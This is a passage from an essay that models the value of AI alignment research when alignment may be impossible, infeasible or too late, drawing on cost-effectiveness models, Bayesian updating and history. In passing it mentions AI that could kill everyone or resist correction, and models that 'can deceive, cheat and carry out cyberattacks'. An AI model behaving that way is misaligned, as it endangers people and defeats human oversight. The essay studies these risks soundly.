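Suppose that people have spent 10,000 person-years on alignment, which is within the range of estimates in the first section, and that D could be up to a million. Then y/z is 100 and ln(y/z) is 4.6, so the next doubling, which takes another 10,000 person-years, has a 15 per cent chance of success. The doubling after that takes 20,000 person-years and adds another 15 percentage points, so each person-year adds half as much to the chance of success.

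In a follow-up from 2014, Cotton-Barratt showed that this model leads back to the three factors. The value of a little extra work comes to kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution (scale), 1/z stands for neglectedness, and k is tractability:

k = θ × p / ln(y/z).

Here p is the probability that people will have solved the problem by the time they have spent y, and θ adjusts for whether success is plausible at the present level of effort. For a perpetual motion machine, p is tiny. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but nobody will manage it soon, so θ is tiny instead. When neither is tiny, that leaves the logarithm, which Cotton-Barratt points out rarely changes the answer by more than about a factor of ten.

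The even spread expresses ignorance, but people usually know something about how difficult a problem is. Nobody thinks an extra $100 spent on nuclear fusion today could produce a working power station tonight. The Global Priorities Project gives another example, a task that combines an unknown part with a predictable part requiring 1,000 units. Its difficulty cannot be below 1,000, so the first few doublings achieve nothing. Alignment may be such a task if any method would need years of testing after someone thought of it.

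### The discount for impossibility

The model assumes that a solution exists. When the Global Priorities Project's essay appeared, a commenter questioned this assumption by asking how long someone should expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. The reply was that if a problem has probability p of being solvable, working on it is worth "exactly p times" what it would be worth if a solution certainly existed.

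So a 30 per cent credence in impossibility multiplies the value of research by 0.7. In the example, the chance that the next doubling succeeds falls from 15 per cent to 10.5 per cent. To lower the value a hundredfold, a sceptic would have to be 99 per cent sure that alignment is impossible. A sound proof of impossibility would reduce the value to zero, but an argument that leaves a careful reader half convinced would only halve it. The other factors can easily differ between causes by far more than a factor of two. For example, according to 80,000 Hours, the world spends over 1,000 times as much on global health as on fighting factory farming.

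A sceptical claim reduces the value of research only if it applies to the kind of success that makes the research valuable. Yampolskiy's proofs concern whether safety can be guaranteed, so they barely affect the value of research that could cut the risk of extinction from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. For that research, p is the probability that such a cut is possible.

### The discount for infeasibility

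A sceptic might instead think that D could be enormous. Raising y/z from 100 to 1,000,000 makes the worst case 10,000 times harder but lowers the chance of success per doubling only from 15 per cent to 5. The value of research therefore falls to a third of what it was, because most of the probability moves to higher difficulties but is still spread over the whole scale.

Only part of this reduction comes from the infeasibility claim. Suppose that R_max, the most effort humanity could ever put into alignment research, is 100 million person-years, or 10,000 times z. If D could be anything up to R_max, each doubling has a 7.5 per cent chance of success. Raising the limit to a million times z puts a third of the probability above R_max, so the chance falls by a third, to 5 per cent. A one-third credence in infeasibility therefore lowers the chance of success by exactly as much as a one-third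 credence in impossibility. The rest of the drop, from 15 per cent to 7.5, comes from thinking that alignment is harder but still feasible.

If people knew that D was larger than R_max, extra research aimed at a full solution would be worth nothing. If the claim is only about human ability, this applies to human research but not necessarily to research by AI systems.

A vast D can reduce the value of research by a factor of three or to nothing, so we can infer very little about that value from the claim that alignment is hard. Suppose that Ann and Raj both call alignment very hard, and both give 1,000 times z as their middle estimate of D. Ann thinks D could be anything from z to a million times z, while Raj thinks it lies between 100 and 10,000 times z. For Ann, the next doubling has a 5 per cent chance of success. For Raj, the next six doublings have no chance, because Raj is more confident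 that alignment is not easy. A sceptic who wants to show that alignment research is a waste of money therefore has to show that easy solutions don't exist, rather than that the problem might be extremely hard.

### The discount for the deadline

For most research, a late solution is still useful. In Cotton-Barratt's fusion example, the world spends $5 billion a year on research, a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. On these assumptions, an extra dollar is worth about $22 because it brings the solution forward a little.

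Alignment is different if a misaligned AI would kill everyone at T, because a solution the following year would help nobody. Only R(T), the total spent by T, matters. If y/z is 100 and the total grows eightfold by T, the chance of success is ln 8 / ln 100, or 45 per cent. That much growth is plausible. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time technical AI safety staff grows by 21 per cent a year. If the total work done grows at the same rate, it increases eightfold in about 11 years.

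Someone with these beliefs thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that alignment won't be solved in time. Extra research changes the outcome only if D is slightly more than the research people would otherwise have done, so it matters only in worlds where the deadline claim would have been true without it. The 55 per cent probability therefore doesn't reduce the value of extra research by 55 per cent. Doubling R(T) has a 15 per cent chance of changing the outcome. If this person then learned that the planned research would definitely fall short, but nothing else about D, the chance would rise to ln 2 / ln 12.5, or 27 per cent.

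The next table assumes 21 per cent growth a year, with z at 10,000 person-years and y at a million.

| Years until T | Total spent by T, in person-years | Chance of success | Chance that one extra person-year makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26,000 | 21 per cent | 1 in 120,000 |
| 10 | 67,000 | 41 per cent | 1 in 310,000 |
| 20 | 450,000 | 83 per cent | 1 in 2.1 million |

An earlier deadline makes the field less likely to succeed, but it makes each extra person-year of research more valuable because fewer other people will have had time to contribute.

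The opposite happens when people know D fairly exactly. Suppose they knew that D was a million person-years and that the world would spend 80,000 by T. Neither another 1,000 person-years nor another 500,000 would then be worth anything. If they knew instead that D was 90,000, an extra 10,000 would be worth as much as alignment itself. Arguing for one last push on these grounds requires knowing D more precisely than anyone does. If D could be anything between 10,000 and a million, the chance that it lies between 80,000 and 90,000 is only 2.6 per cent.

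### An uncertain deadline

Nobody knows T, and using an average date would undervalue extra work. Suppose T is equally likely to be 5 or 20 years away. An extra person-year then has, on average, a 1 in 230,000 chance of making the difference. If T were certain to be 12.5 years away, the chance would be 1 in 500,000. About 95 per cent of the value comes from the possibility that T is 5 years away.

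Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this reasoning to compare work for a world where human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work for one where it arrived in the 50 years after that. He multiplied three ratios, using the median guesses of a few colleagues:

- The early world was 0.22 times as likely as the later one.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early world, because people could see more clearly what it would need.
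- The later world would receive ten times as much work in total.

The product is 3.3, so extra work for the early world was about three times as valuable, even though that world was less than a quarter as likely. The estimates are more than ten years old and varied widely. Guesses for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, enough to reverse the conclusion.

Cotton-Barratt's second model also reverses the result that an early deadline makes extra work more valuable. It assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase today leaves the total 1 per cent higher for ever. In this model, work for the world with the later deadline is about one and a half times as valuable as work for the world with the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models.

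Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives a mixed answer for similar reasons. An early deadline leaves more for each person to do, but a later one gives money, staff and knowledge more time to grow. In the effective altruism movement, they have historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. The note concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve the most if fully automated AI research arrives in 2 to 10 years, with direct work mattering most at the early end and funding at the later end.

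### What is a later deadline worth?

Under the deadline claim, people can also try to move T. In the example with 21 per cent growth, each year of delay adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of success if research keeps growing during the delay. The proposal Axios described, to stretch development from about a year to a decade, would therefore add about 37 points.

If D is known to be a million person-years and the planned budget is 80,000, research is certain to fail without a delay. The total would reach a million after another 13 years and a few months of growth, so a 14-year delay would allow research to succeed, but a 12-year delay would achieve nothing.

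In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the drawbacks of delay for people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and an aligned superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching it immediately therefore gives them a longer expected life than never launching it, provided the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

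On those assumptions, waiting a year loses at most about 62 million lives. But if failure would kill 8 billion people, reducing the risk by 4 percentage points saves about 330 million lives in expectation, so the delay is worthwhile as long as safety research keeps reducing the risk at that rate. Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow, because a short wait is enough when progress is very fast and waiting gains little when it is very slow. When the initial risk is extremely high and there is no progress, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

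The impossibility claim describes this last case, if "impossible" means that the system would almost certainly kill everyone. Delay would not improve the odds, so the only reason to wait would be to avoid launching. Bostrom's model counts only existing people, and someone who also cared about future generations would accept longer delays.

### The three discounts compared

The table's baseline is someone who thinks D could be anything up to 100 times z and expects the total to grow eightfold by T. Each row changes one of this person's beliefs.

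| Claim | Change of belief | Effect on the value of extra research | Effect if the sceptic is certain | Does a later T help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | A 30 per cent credence that no solution exists | Multiplied by 0.7 | Worth nothing | No |
| Infeasibility | D could be up to a million times z | Divided by 3 | Worth nothing | No, if D exceeds R_max |
| Deadline | The total only doubles by T | Each extra person-year is worth four times as much, though the chance of success falls from 45 to 15 per cent | Small additions are worth nothing if D is known to be far above R(T) | Yes, possibly a great deal |

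The starting point is very favourable to research. With 80,000 person-years spent by T, one more has a 1 in 370,000 chance of determining whether alignment succeeds. If success would save 8 billion people, that extra person-year saves about 22,000 lives on average. For someone 99 per cent sure that alignment is impossible, the figure is still about 220. These estimates come from multiplying a huge stake by a small and very uncertain probability, so they are better for comparing beliefs than for measuring how much good a researcher does.

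### How much can tractability vary?

A more general argument suggests that sceptics should rarely apply a huge discount. If doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10 per cent chance of solving it, a problem ten times less tractable would have a 1 per cent chance per doubling. It would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach a 10 per cent chance. Some writers on priorities think that, with so much more effort, humanity would have a better than 10 per cent chance of solving almost any problem that has a solution. One of their examples of a very hard task was proving the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude did in November 2026. At the other extreme, a single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and important problems that easy are rare. Most problems should therefore lie within a hundredfold range of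 tractability.

For alignment, 1,000 times the present effort would be about 10 million person-years, or three times what rocketry took up to the end of Apollo. That increase is about ten doublings, so anyone who gives it at least a 10 per cent chance of success, and thinks each doubling is equally likely to succeed, must give the next doubling at least a 1 per cent chance. But a sceptic can reject either assumption. Raj, for example, rejects the second, giving a thousandfold increase an even chance of success but still considering the next doubling worthless.

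Those who argue that returns to research are usually logarithmic accept three kinds of exception, and the sceptics' claims fall under them. The first is a problem that has no solution even in theory, which matches the claim that alignment is impossible. The second is a problem that no one has a plan for solving, such as teleportation, which matches the claim that alignment is beyond human ability. The third is a problem whose returns are not logarithmic, so that the next doubling of effort is unusually unproductive.

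Returns are often roughly logarithmic even when a field contains many problems instead of one. In an essay, Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, with researchers working on every unsolved problem at once. Extra work was about a quarter as productive after 1,000 units of effort as after 200, close to the fifth that exactly logarithmic returns would give.

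Alignment, unlike that field, may not benefit from each problem it solves. Suppose people must solve ten separate problems by T, and each has the 45 per cent chance of being solved from the earlier example. The chance of solving all ten is about 1 in 3,000. Doubling the resources for each problem raises it to about 1 in 160. That gain of 0.6 percentage points is about a twenty-fifth of the 15 points gained when there is only one problem. But the next doubling would add much more, because returns now increase with effort. People who share Yudkowsky's view that alignment is a long list of separate lethal problems therefore have good reason to expect little from modest funding and more from a very large programme or a long delay.

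### When the outcome may already be settled

Another model starts from the chance of success instead of D. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) illustrates it with a campaign for a city council bill that seems to have even odds of passing. In one case, the councillors are undecided. In the other, the mayor has already decided, the councillors will follow, and nobody outside knows what the decision is. The odds are the same, but lobbying is much more useful in the first case.

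Let q be the true chance of success by default. The model assumes that a unit of effort always shifts the logarithm of the odds, q/(1 − q), by the same amount, α. A small effort then changes q by α × q(1 − q). The change is largest when q is a half and shrinks towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1. Since nobody knows q, what matters is the average, which Forethought calls expected movability. If m is the mean of someone's estimates of q,

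expected movability = α × [m(1 − m) − variance].

The formula follows because the average of q(1 − q) is the average of q minus the average of q², and the average of q² is m² plus the variance. For a given mean, effort makes less difference when the estimates are more widely spread.

Suppose a sceptic gives a 50 per cent chance to alignment being impossible, and otherwise gives it even odds of success. Then q is either 0 or 0.5, with a mean m of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625. The value of research is therefore (0.25 × 0.75 − 0.0625)α, or 0.125α. Treating the 25 per cent as an ordinary chance ignores the variance and gives 0.1875α, which is 50 per cent too high. Without the impossibility claim the value would be 0.25α, so a 50 per cent credence in impossibility exactly halves it, as in Cotton-Barratt's model.

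The same 25 per cent can imply other values. If there is a 25 per cent chance that success is guaranteed and a 75 per cent chance that failure is guaranteed, the variance is 0.1875 and movability is zero. A sceptic's overall probability of doom is therefore not enough on its own to work out the value of research.

Research is also worth less to optimists. For someone certain that q is 95 per cent, the value is 0.0475, about a fifth of that at even odds. If q is 0.5 per cent, as it would be for someone who shared Yudkowsky's estimate of a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI, the value is 0.005, a fiftieth of that at even odds. No spread of estimates with the same mean could raise this value, because variance is never negative.

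Forethought developed the model to estimate the value of making the future excellent, given that humanity survives. The model's author estimated that uncertainty about how hard this is reduced the value of working on it by about 60 per cent. The reduction for work on survival was smaller because people have more evidence about survival, such as the nuclear crises that came close to disaster. The author was struck by how small the reductions were, even for beliefs that made the outcome look almost settled.

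The model's weak point is that it takes α as given. α varies enormously between problems, and the formula holds only if α doesn't depend on q. If effort shifts the odds less in worlds where alignment is very hard, the formula overstates the value of effort for anyone who gives those worlds much weight.

A fixed α also hides how an earlier deadline affects the value of research. If total effort only doubles by T instead of growing eightfold, the chance of success in Cotton-Barratt's model falls from 45 to 15 per cent. With α fixed, the value of an extra person-year would roughly halve, but in Cotton-Barratt's model it quadruples. The two results are closer if α is four times larger when total effort is four times smaller, as it should be if a given percentage increase in effort always shifts the odds equally. An extra person-year is then worth about twice as much under the earlier deadline.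 An earlier deadline therefore makes extra research about two or four times as valuable, depending on the model, as long as D might still be within reach.

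## What does the lack of a solution so far tell us?

Researchers have worked on alignment for more than twenty years without solving it. Sceptics cite this record, but it is consistent with several explanations: researchers may have tried bad approaches, the problem may need more work, or it may have no solution. The value of research falls in proportion to the probability that alignment is impossible, so it matters how much the record should raise that probability.

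### Bad approach or hard problem?

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who cannot tell whether a lack of success is due to a flawed approach or a hard problem. The paper is about research and invention in general, not alignment. At any time the solver can think up a new approach at a fixed cost, and that approach is either valid or flawed. Effort on a flawed approach never succeeds, while effort on a valid one succeeds at a random time, with a higher average rate if the problem is easy than if it is hard. The solver sees only whether it has succeeded, and prefers to succeed sooner.

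Suppose the solver knows how hard the problem is. The best plan is then to give each approach the same fixed amount of effort, drop it, and never go back. If the solver doesn't know, the best plan does go back. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75 per cent chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and success on a valid approach comes twice as fast if the problem is easy. The solver works on one approach until time 1.06 and on another until 2.12, then divides effort between the two until 2.25, and only then thinks up a third. Wu's formulas give the solver's beliefs along the way:

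| Time | Tried without success | Chance that the first approach is valid | Chance that the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 75 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1.06 | One approach | 41 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 2.12 | Two approaches | 43 per cent | 69 per cent |

The first approach looks slightly better after the second one fails, because the second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. If the problem is hard, even a valid approach could easily have produced nothing by time 1.06, so the first approach's failure is weaker evidence against it than it seemed. The solver now expects slower progress on everything, which makes a new approach less attractive to start, so it is worth giving the old ones more time.

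The contrast depends on all approaches looking equally promising at the start. Wu notes that if some look better than others, a solver may return to old ones even when the problem's difficulty is known, because the remaining untried ones are less promising. Carnehl and Schneider found in an earlier model, which Wu cites, that a deadline can have the same effect.

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so when researchers drop an approach, that is only weak evidence against it. For example, MIRI gave up its attempt to turn alignment into mathematics mostly for lack of time. But Wu's solver can recognise success at once and fail any number of times, and alignment researchers may be able to do neither.

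Wu also lets the success rate for a hard problem be zero, so that "hard" means impossible. Each exhausted approach is then lasting evidence that the problem is impossible, and the solver stops thinking up new approaches after a finite number. If the rate is even slightly above zero, the solver never stops. After failing for long enough, the solver concludes that every approach so far was flawed. Flawed approaches fail on easy and hard problems alike, so their failure isn't evidence that the problem is hard, and thinking up another approach looks worthwhile again.

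For example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a problem is impossible, and that each approach has a 10 per cent chance of working if it isn't. The probability of impossibility rises to 22 per cent after one approach has been tried fully without success, 42 per cent after ten, and 67 per cent after twenty. These figures assume that the approaches are independent. Ten variations on one idea might all fail for the same reason, and their failures would then be little more informative than a single failure.

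### How far should failure move a sceptic?

We can also measure the search so far by the effort spent on it. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 20 per cent credence that alignment is impossible, and spreads the rest evenly on a logarithmic scale over values of D, the work needed for a solution, from 1 to 10,000 units. Each tenfold range of D then gets 20 per cent.

| Possibility | At the start | After 10 units without success | After 100 units | After 1,000 units |
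|---|---|---|---|---|
| D from 1 to 10 | 20 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D from 10 to 100 | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| D from 100 to 1,000 | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 33 per cent | 0 |
| D from 1,000 to 10,000 | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Impossible | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |

Failure after a hundred units rules out half of the possible values of D, so Bayes' rule gives impossibility a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 per cent. The other surviving possibilities become more probable by the same amount. If humanity could never spend more than 1,000 units, the fourth row is the infeasibility claim, and it also rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Failure so far is not evidence for impossibility over infeasibility, or over the view that researchers need a few hundred more units, because it was certain under all three.

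The size of the update depends on how likely the sceptic thought early success was. If D could be anything up to a million units, the same 100 units of unsuccessful research would raise the probability of impossibility to only 27 per cent. If the sceptic had instead thought that D must be between 50 and 10,000, the probability would rise to 22 per cent.

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), shows the same effect for a different problem, building AI with human abilities in virtually all cognitive domains. The study treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial with an unknown chance of success, and lowers its estimate of that chance after every failure. It also considers assigning some initial probability to such AI being impossible.

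Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20 per cent chance that such AI was impossible and that, if it was possible, the first year of research had a 50 per cent chance of producing it. The study's formula implies that by 2020, after 64 years of failure, they should have been 94 per cent sure it was impossible. If they had given the first year a 1 per cent chance instead, they should have been only 29 per cent sure. Coefficient Giving rejects the 50 per cent figure because highly ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

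*How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that people have spent 3,600 to 27,000 person-years on alignment so far. Suppose a sceptic began with a 20 per cent chance that alignment is impossible, and otherwise thought D could be anything from 100 to 100 million person-years. That much work without a solution should have raised the 20 per cent to between 25 and 30 per cent. Even the larger rise would reduce the value of research by only an eighth through the discount for impossibility. Someone who always expected alignment to take at least 100,000 person-years should not have changed their mind.

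Even these figures may be too high, because they are based on treating the absence of a solution as a failed attempt. No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody has tried to align one and failed.

### How people have proved things impossible

In the best-known cases, people established impossibility with a theorem or a physical law. Failure alone was never enough.

In the 1920s Hilbert wanted to put all of mathematics on a single set of axioms and prove, by elementary means, that they would never lead to a contradiction. In September 1930 he declared in Königsberg, "We must know. We will know!" Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem in the same city the day before. Gödel soon added that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

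Hilbert's programme had been going fairly well before Gödel published his theorems, and Hilbert's colleagues had proved the consistency of some weaker systems. Steady progress on the easier parts of a problem therefore does not show that the whole problem can be solved. Gödel's theorems showed that Hilbert's standard was impossible to meet, but mathematicians kept looking for consistency proofs. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen met a weaker standard by proving that arithmetic is consistent, using a principle that cannot be proved within arithmetic.

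Geometers spent about two thousand years looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that there isn't one. But Archimedes had known how to do it with two marks on the ruler. The long failure and the proof were both evidence about what can be done with a compass and an unmarked ruler.

A long record of failure can be a good enough reason to stop reading proposals, even if it doesn't prove that a solution is impossible. In 1775, the Paris Academy of Sciences rightly stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines and proposed angle trisections. Physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion, until the 1840s.

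The same policy would have been a mistake for flight. On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac, *The New York Times* suggested that a working one might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. But birds had already shown that something heavier than air could fly, and alignment has no such example.

### Are most engineering problems unsolvable?

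Ellen argues that impossibility should be the starting assumption. On this view, most combinations of things that someone could ask engineers to achieve have no solution, and people believe otherwise because they mostly hear about the problems engineers solved. Ellen presents these points as reasons to question whether alignment is possible, but says they are not conclusive.

The claim about specifiable problems is plausible. Suppose someone lists ten requirements at random, and each pair has an independent 5 per cent chance of being contradictory. There are 45 pairs, so the chance that the list contains no contradiction is 0.95^45, or about 10 per cent. With twenty requirements there are 190 pairs, and the chance falls to about 1 in 17,000.

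But engineers don't choose requirements at random, and they drop the ones that conflict. For example, designers of databases spread over many computers want every copy of the data to agree and every request to get an answer, even when the network between the computers fails. Theorists proved in 2002 that no system can guarantee all of this. Designers now decide which guarantee to give up during a failure, and such databases are widely used.

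Ellen's argument is therefore strongest against the most demanding versions of alignment. Landry calls the goal a "Perpetual General Benefit Machine", which must run for ever, rewrite its own code, rebuild its own hardware, and stay safe and beneficial for all humans everywhere. With so many requirements, two may well conflict. Yudkowsky's standard, that somebody survives, is much less demanding.

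Ellen is also right that memory is biased. If people solved 50 problems out of 150 but remembered every success and only one failure in ten, they would recall 50 successes and 10 failures and conclude that 83 per cent of problems are solvable, when the true figure is 33 per cent. Lists of open problems have the opposite bias, because a problem leaves the list once someone solves it. Problems that have stayed on a list for decades are unusually hard, whatever proportion of all problems is solvable.

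A fairer sample is a list that someone wrote before knowing the answers. Hilbert published a list of 23 problems in 1900, and mathematicians have since settled most of those that were precise enough to settle. Some of the answers were positive and others negative. Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, asked for a method to tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. These were questions in mathematics, so they give no base rate for engineering, and nobody seems to have a comparable list of engineering goals. Ellen's argument is a good reason to start with a substantial probability of impossibility, such as the 20 per cent above, but not with near certainty.

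### What would separate the three claims?

Since past failure supports all three claims equally, only evidence that they predict differently can separate them.

A proof about systems that people would choose to build would support the impossibility claim. It would have to show that these systems cannot meet even a modest standard, such as a 50% chance that people survive, and its premises would have to be true of physical machines. The theorems so far concern perfect guarantees or arbitrary programs. Without a proof, the most suggestive evidence would be many different approaches failing for the same reason, as perpetual motion machines did. Wu's solver learns only that it has not yet succeeded, but researchers can often find out why an approach failed.

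**A scaling law for alignment effort** would be evidence for or against the infeasibility claim. Researchers would measure how much work it takes to keep misbehaviour below a fixed rate in each generation of models. Suppose the present generation needs 10,000 person-years and humanity could never devote more than 100 million. If the effort needed rises tenfold with each generation, it reaches the limit after four generations. If it only doubles, it reaches the limit after more than thirteen, and if it levels off, it may never do so. Chen and colleagues' tests on models up to 4.7 times larger cover too narrow a range to establish such a law. Any law measured on weak systems could also break down once a system can resist correction.

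The deadline claim predicts **steady progress that falls behind capabilities**. For example, researchers might need two years to learn how to align systems as capable as those of 2026, three years for those of 2028 and four for those of 2030. They would succeed each time, which we wouldn't expect if alignment were impossible. But if the systems of 2030 were the first that could kill everyone, the solution would come four years late. A pause in development would also test the deadline claim, because researchers should catch up during the pause if the claim is true.

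Even imperfect evidence of this kind can be more useful than another decade without a solution. After 100 units of failure, the sceptic in the table gave 33 per cent each to a D within humanity's reach, a D beyond it and no solution at all. Suppose researchers then make steady progress, which is twice as likely if D is within reach as otherwise. The factor is only two because, as Hilbert's programme showed, people can make progress on an impossible problem. The probabilities become 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Even if D is within reach, the solution could still come too late, depending on how the lag compares with the time left before T.

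## What work remains worth doing under each claim?

Evidence that could distinguish between the three claims may take years to arrive, and funders, governments and AI companies have to act before then. Work that is useless if one claim is true may be the best use of money if another is true.

### If alignment is impossible

If aligning a superintelligence is impossible, looking for a method achieves nothing. Trying to prove the impossibility becomes more valuable, but a proof saves lives only if it changes what people build. Suppose that alignment is impossible, that companies have an 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligence, and that a proof would lower this to 40 per cent. A research programme with a one-in-ten chance of finding the proof then reduces the risk of disaster by 4 percentage points.

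The existing theorems give companies little reason to stop, because they concern arbitrary programs or perfect guarantees. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) tries to make impossibility results useful to engineers. Each of its sixteen results includes a boundary that engineers can compute, the penalty for crossing it and a rule for designing around it. The main result is a limit on how many steps a transformer can reason through before its accuracy collapses. Guo calculates this limit from the network's size, finds values between 19 and 31 in twelve designs, and argues that training cannot raise it. Systems that use outside tools do better.

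A similar theorem about alignment might give a measurable level of capability above which nobody could keep the risk of catastrophe below 10 per cent. Governments could write that level into law.

They would then have to enforce the law for as long as anyone could build such a system. A ban with a 2 per cent chance of failing each year has an 82 per cent chance of lasting a decade but only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. A decade might be enough under the deadline claim, but a temporary pause only postpones the harm if alignment is impossible. Even then, ten more years of life for everyone is worth something.

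Society can also prepare for failures, as Großmann's argument about institutions suggests. Secure computer networks, fast vaccine production and power grids that people can run by hand would limit the damage from AI systems too weak to kill everyone, but would do little against a hostile superintelligence. Such measures matter most to a sceptic who thinks people can make failures rare but never rule them out.

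### If alignment is infeasible

When a problem would take more work than people can ever do, they can look for an easier one that is still worth solving. In the worked example from the first section, reducing the chance of failure to one in a million takes 200 billion person-years, and humanity can never supply more than 100 million. Under the same formula, reducing it to one in a hundred takes about 20 million. A sceptic who believed those figures should stop funding the first goal and consider funding the second.

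Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to check, or build narrower systems. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't need to be able to run a company or persuade voters, so its developer has much less to verify. If the claim is about the limits of human ability, the most useful work is on AI systems that can do the research and on ways to check what they propose. Under both versions of the claim, hiring more people to work on the original problem loses its value.

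In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky objects that building narrow systems doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. A sponge is perfectly safe, he writes, but making one won't prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. He also doubts that developers can confine a general ability to one use, since whatever a system learns about driving red cars will also work for blue ones.

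The first point applies only if the safe system has to stop the competitors by itself. If governments enforce a limit on capability, a narrow system only has to be useful and safe. Research on narrow systems is therefore worth much more with such a limit in place. The limit is also easier to maintain if people can get many of AI's benefits without breaking it. The point about red and blue cars is harder to answer for systems built from general-purpose models, which already have abilities their users don't need.

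### If alignment will come too late

Under the deadline claim, research aimed at a full solution keeps its value, and so does anything that delays dangerous systems. How much a delay helps that research depends partly on how much of the work must be done in sequence.

Some research has to be done in sequence because each step depends on the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this "serial depth" and compares it to building a skyscraper, where workers must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Other research can be done in parallel, as when a thousand people test a thousand systems at once. Suppose solving alignment takes 40,000 person-years of parallel work, followed by six years of experiments that each depend on the result of the previous one.

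| Researchers | Parallel work | Sequential work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 years | 6 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 40,000 | 1 year | 6 years | 7 years |
| Unlimited | almost none | 6 years | 6 years |

If dangerous systems are five years away, no number of researchers is enough. A two-year delay makes success possible, but only with 40,000 researchers. With 5,000, the delay would have to last nine years. Extra time and extra researchers therefore each make the other more valuable in this case.

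Delay and faster research can make each other more valuable even when the work isn't sequential. The example in the section on discounts had ten separate problems, all of which had to be solved, each with a 45 per cent chance of being solved in time. Doubling the total work on each problem, through either delay or faster research, adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of solving all ten. Doing both quadruples the work and adds about 6 points, roughly five times the sum of the separate gains. With only one problem, each doubling adds 15 points and both together add 30, so neither makes the other more valuable.

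AI agents that do research may be able to finish a sequence of experiments sooner. An agent that plans, trains and tests a model in an afternoon can go through far more rounds in a year than a human team can. But it can't shorten a trial whose purpose is to see how a system behaves over a year of use.

The need to do some research sequentially is a reason to start early, but Ord thought other considerations favoured waiting. People are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so specialised research done decades ahead may address the wrong risk or the wrong solution. Ord considered it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Work that set a better direction for the field, or brought more people into it, might be ten times as valuable if done early. Ord was least certain about the argument from sequential research, because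 examples from business suggested that it justified a head start of only a couple of years.

When Ord wrote, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. At 21 per cent a year, the estimated growth rate of technical safety staff, effort grows 117-fold in 25 years but only 2.6-fold in five. If dangerous systems are now a few years away, Ord's reasoning favours direct research over recruitment. Ord expected career advice to shift this way as the danger came closer.

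Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies similar reasoning to pauses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to understand dangerous ones was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something relevant to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible if the remaining work is mostly experiments on systems like today's, but not if researchers are missing ideas that usually take decades to find.

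### What the companies and MIRI propose

In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company divided the possibilities into three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** existing techniques are already largely sufficient.
- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

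Anthropic wrote that in a pessimistic scenario, which fits either the impossibility or the infeasibility claim, it would gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and sound the alarm. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the world might instead halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety, a response that presupposes the deadline claim. Anthropic focused its own research on the intermediate scenarios, where it expected to make the most difference.

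Anthropic also planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but this is weaker than a commitment that specifies a test.

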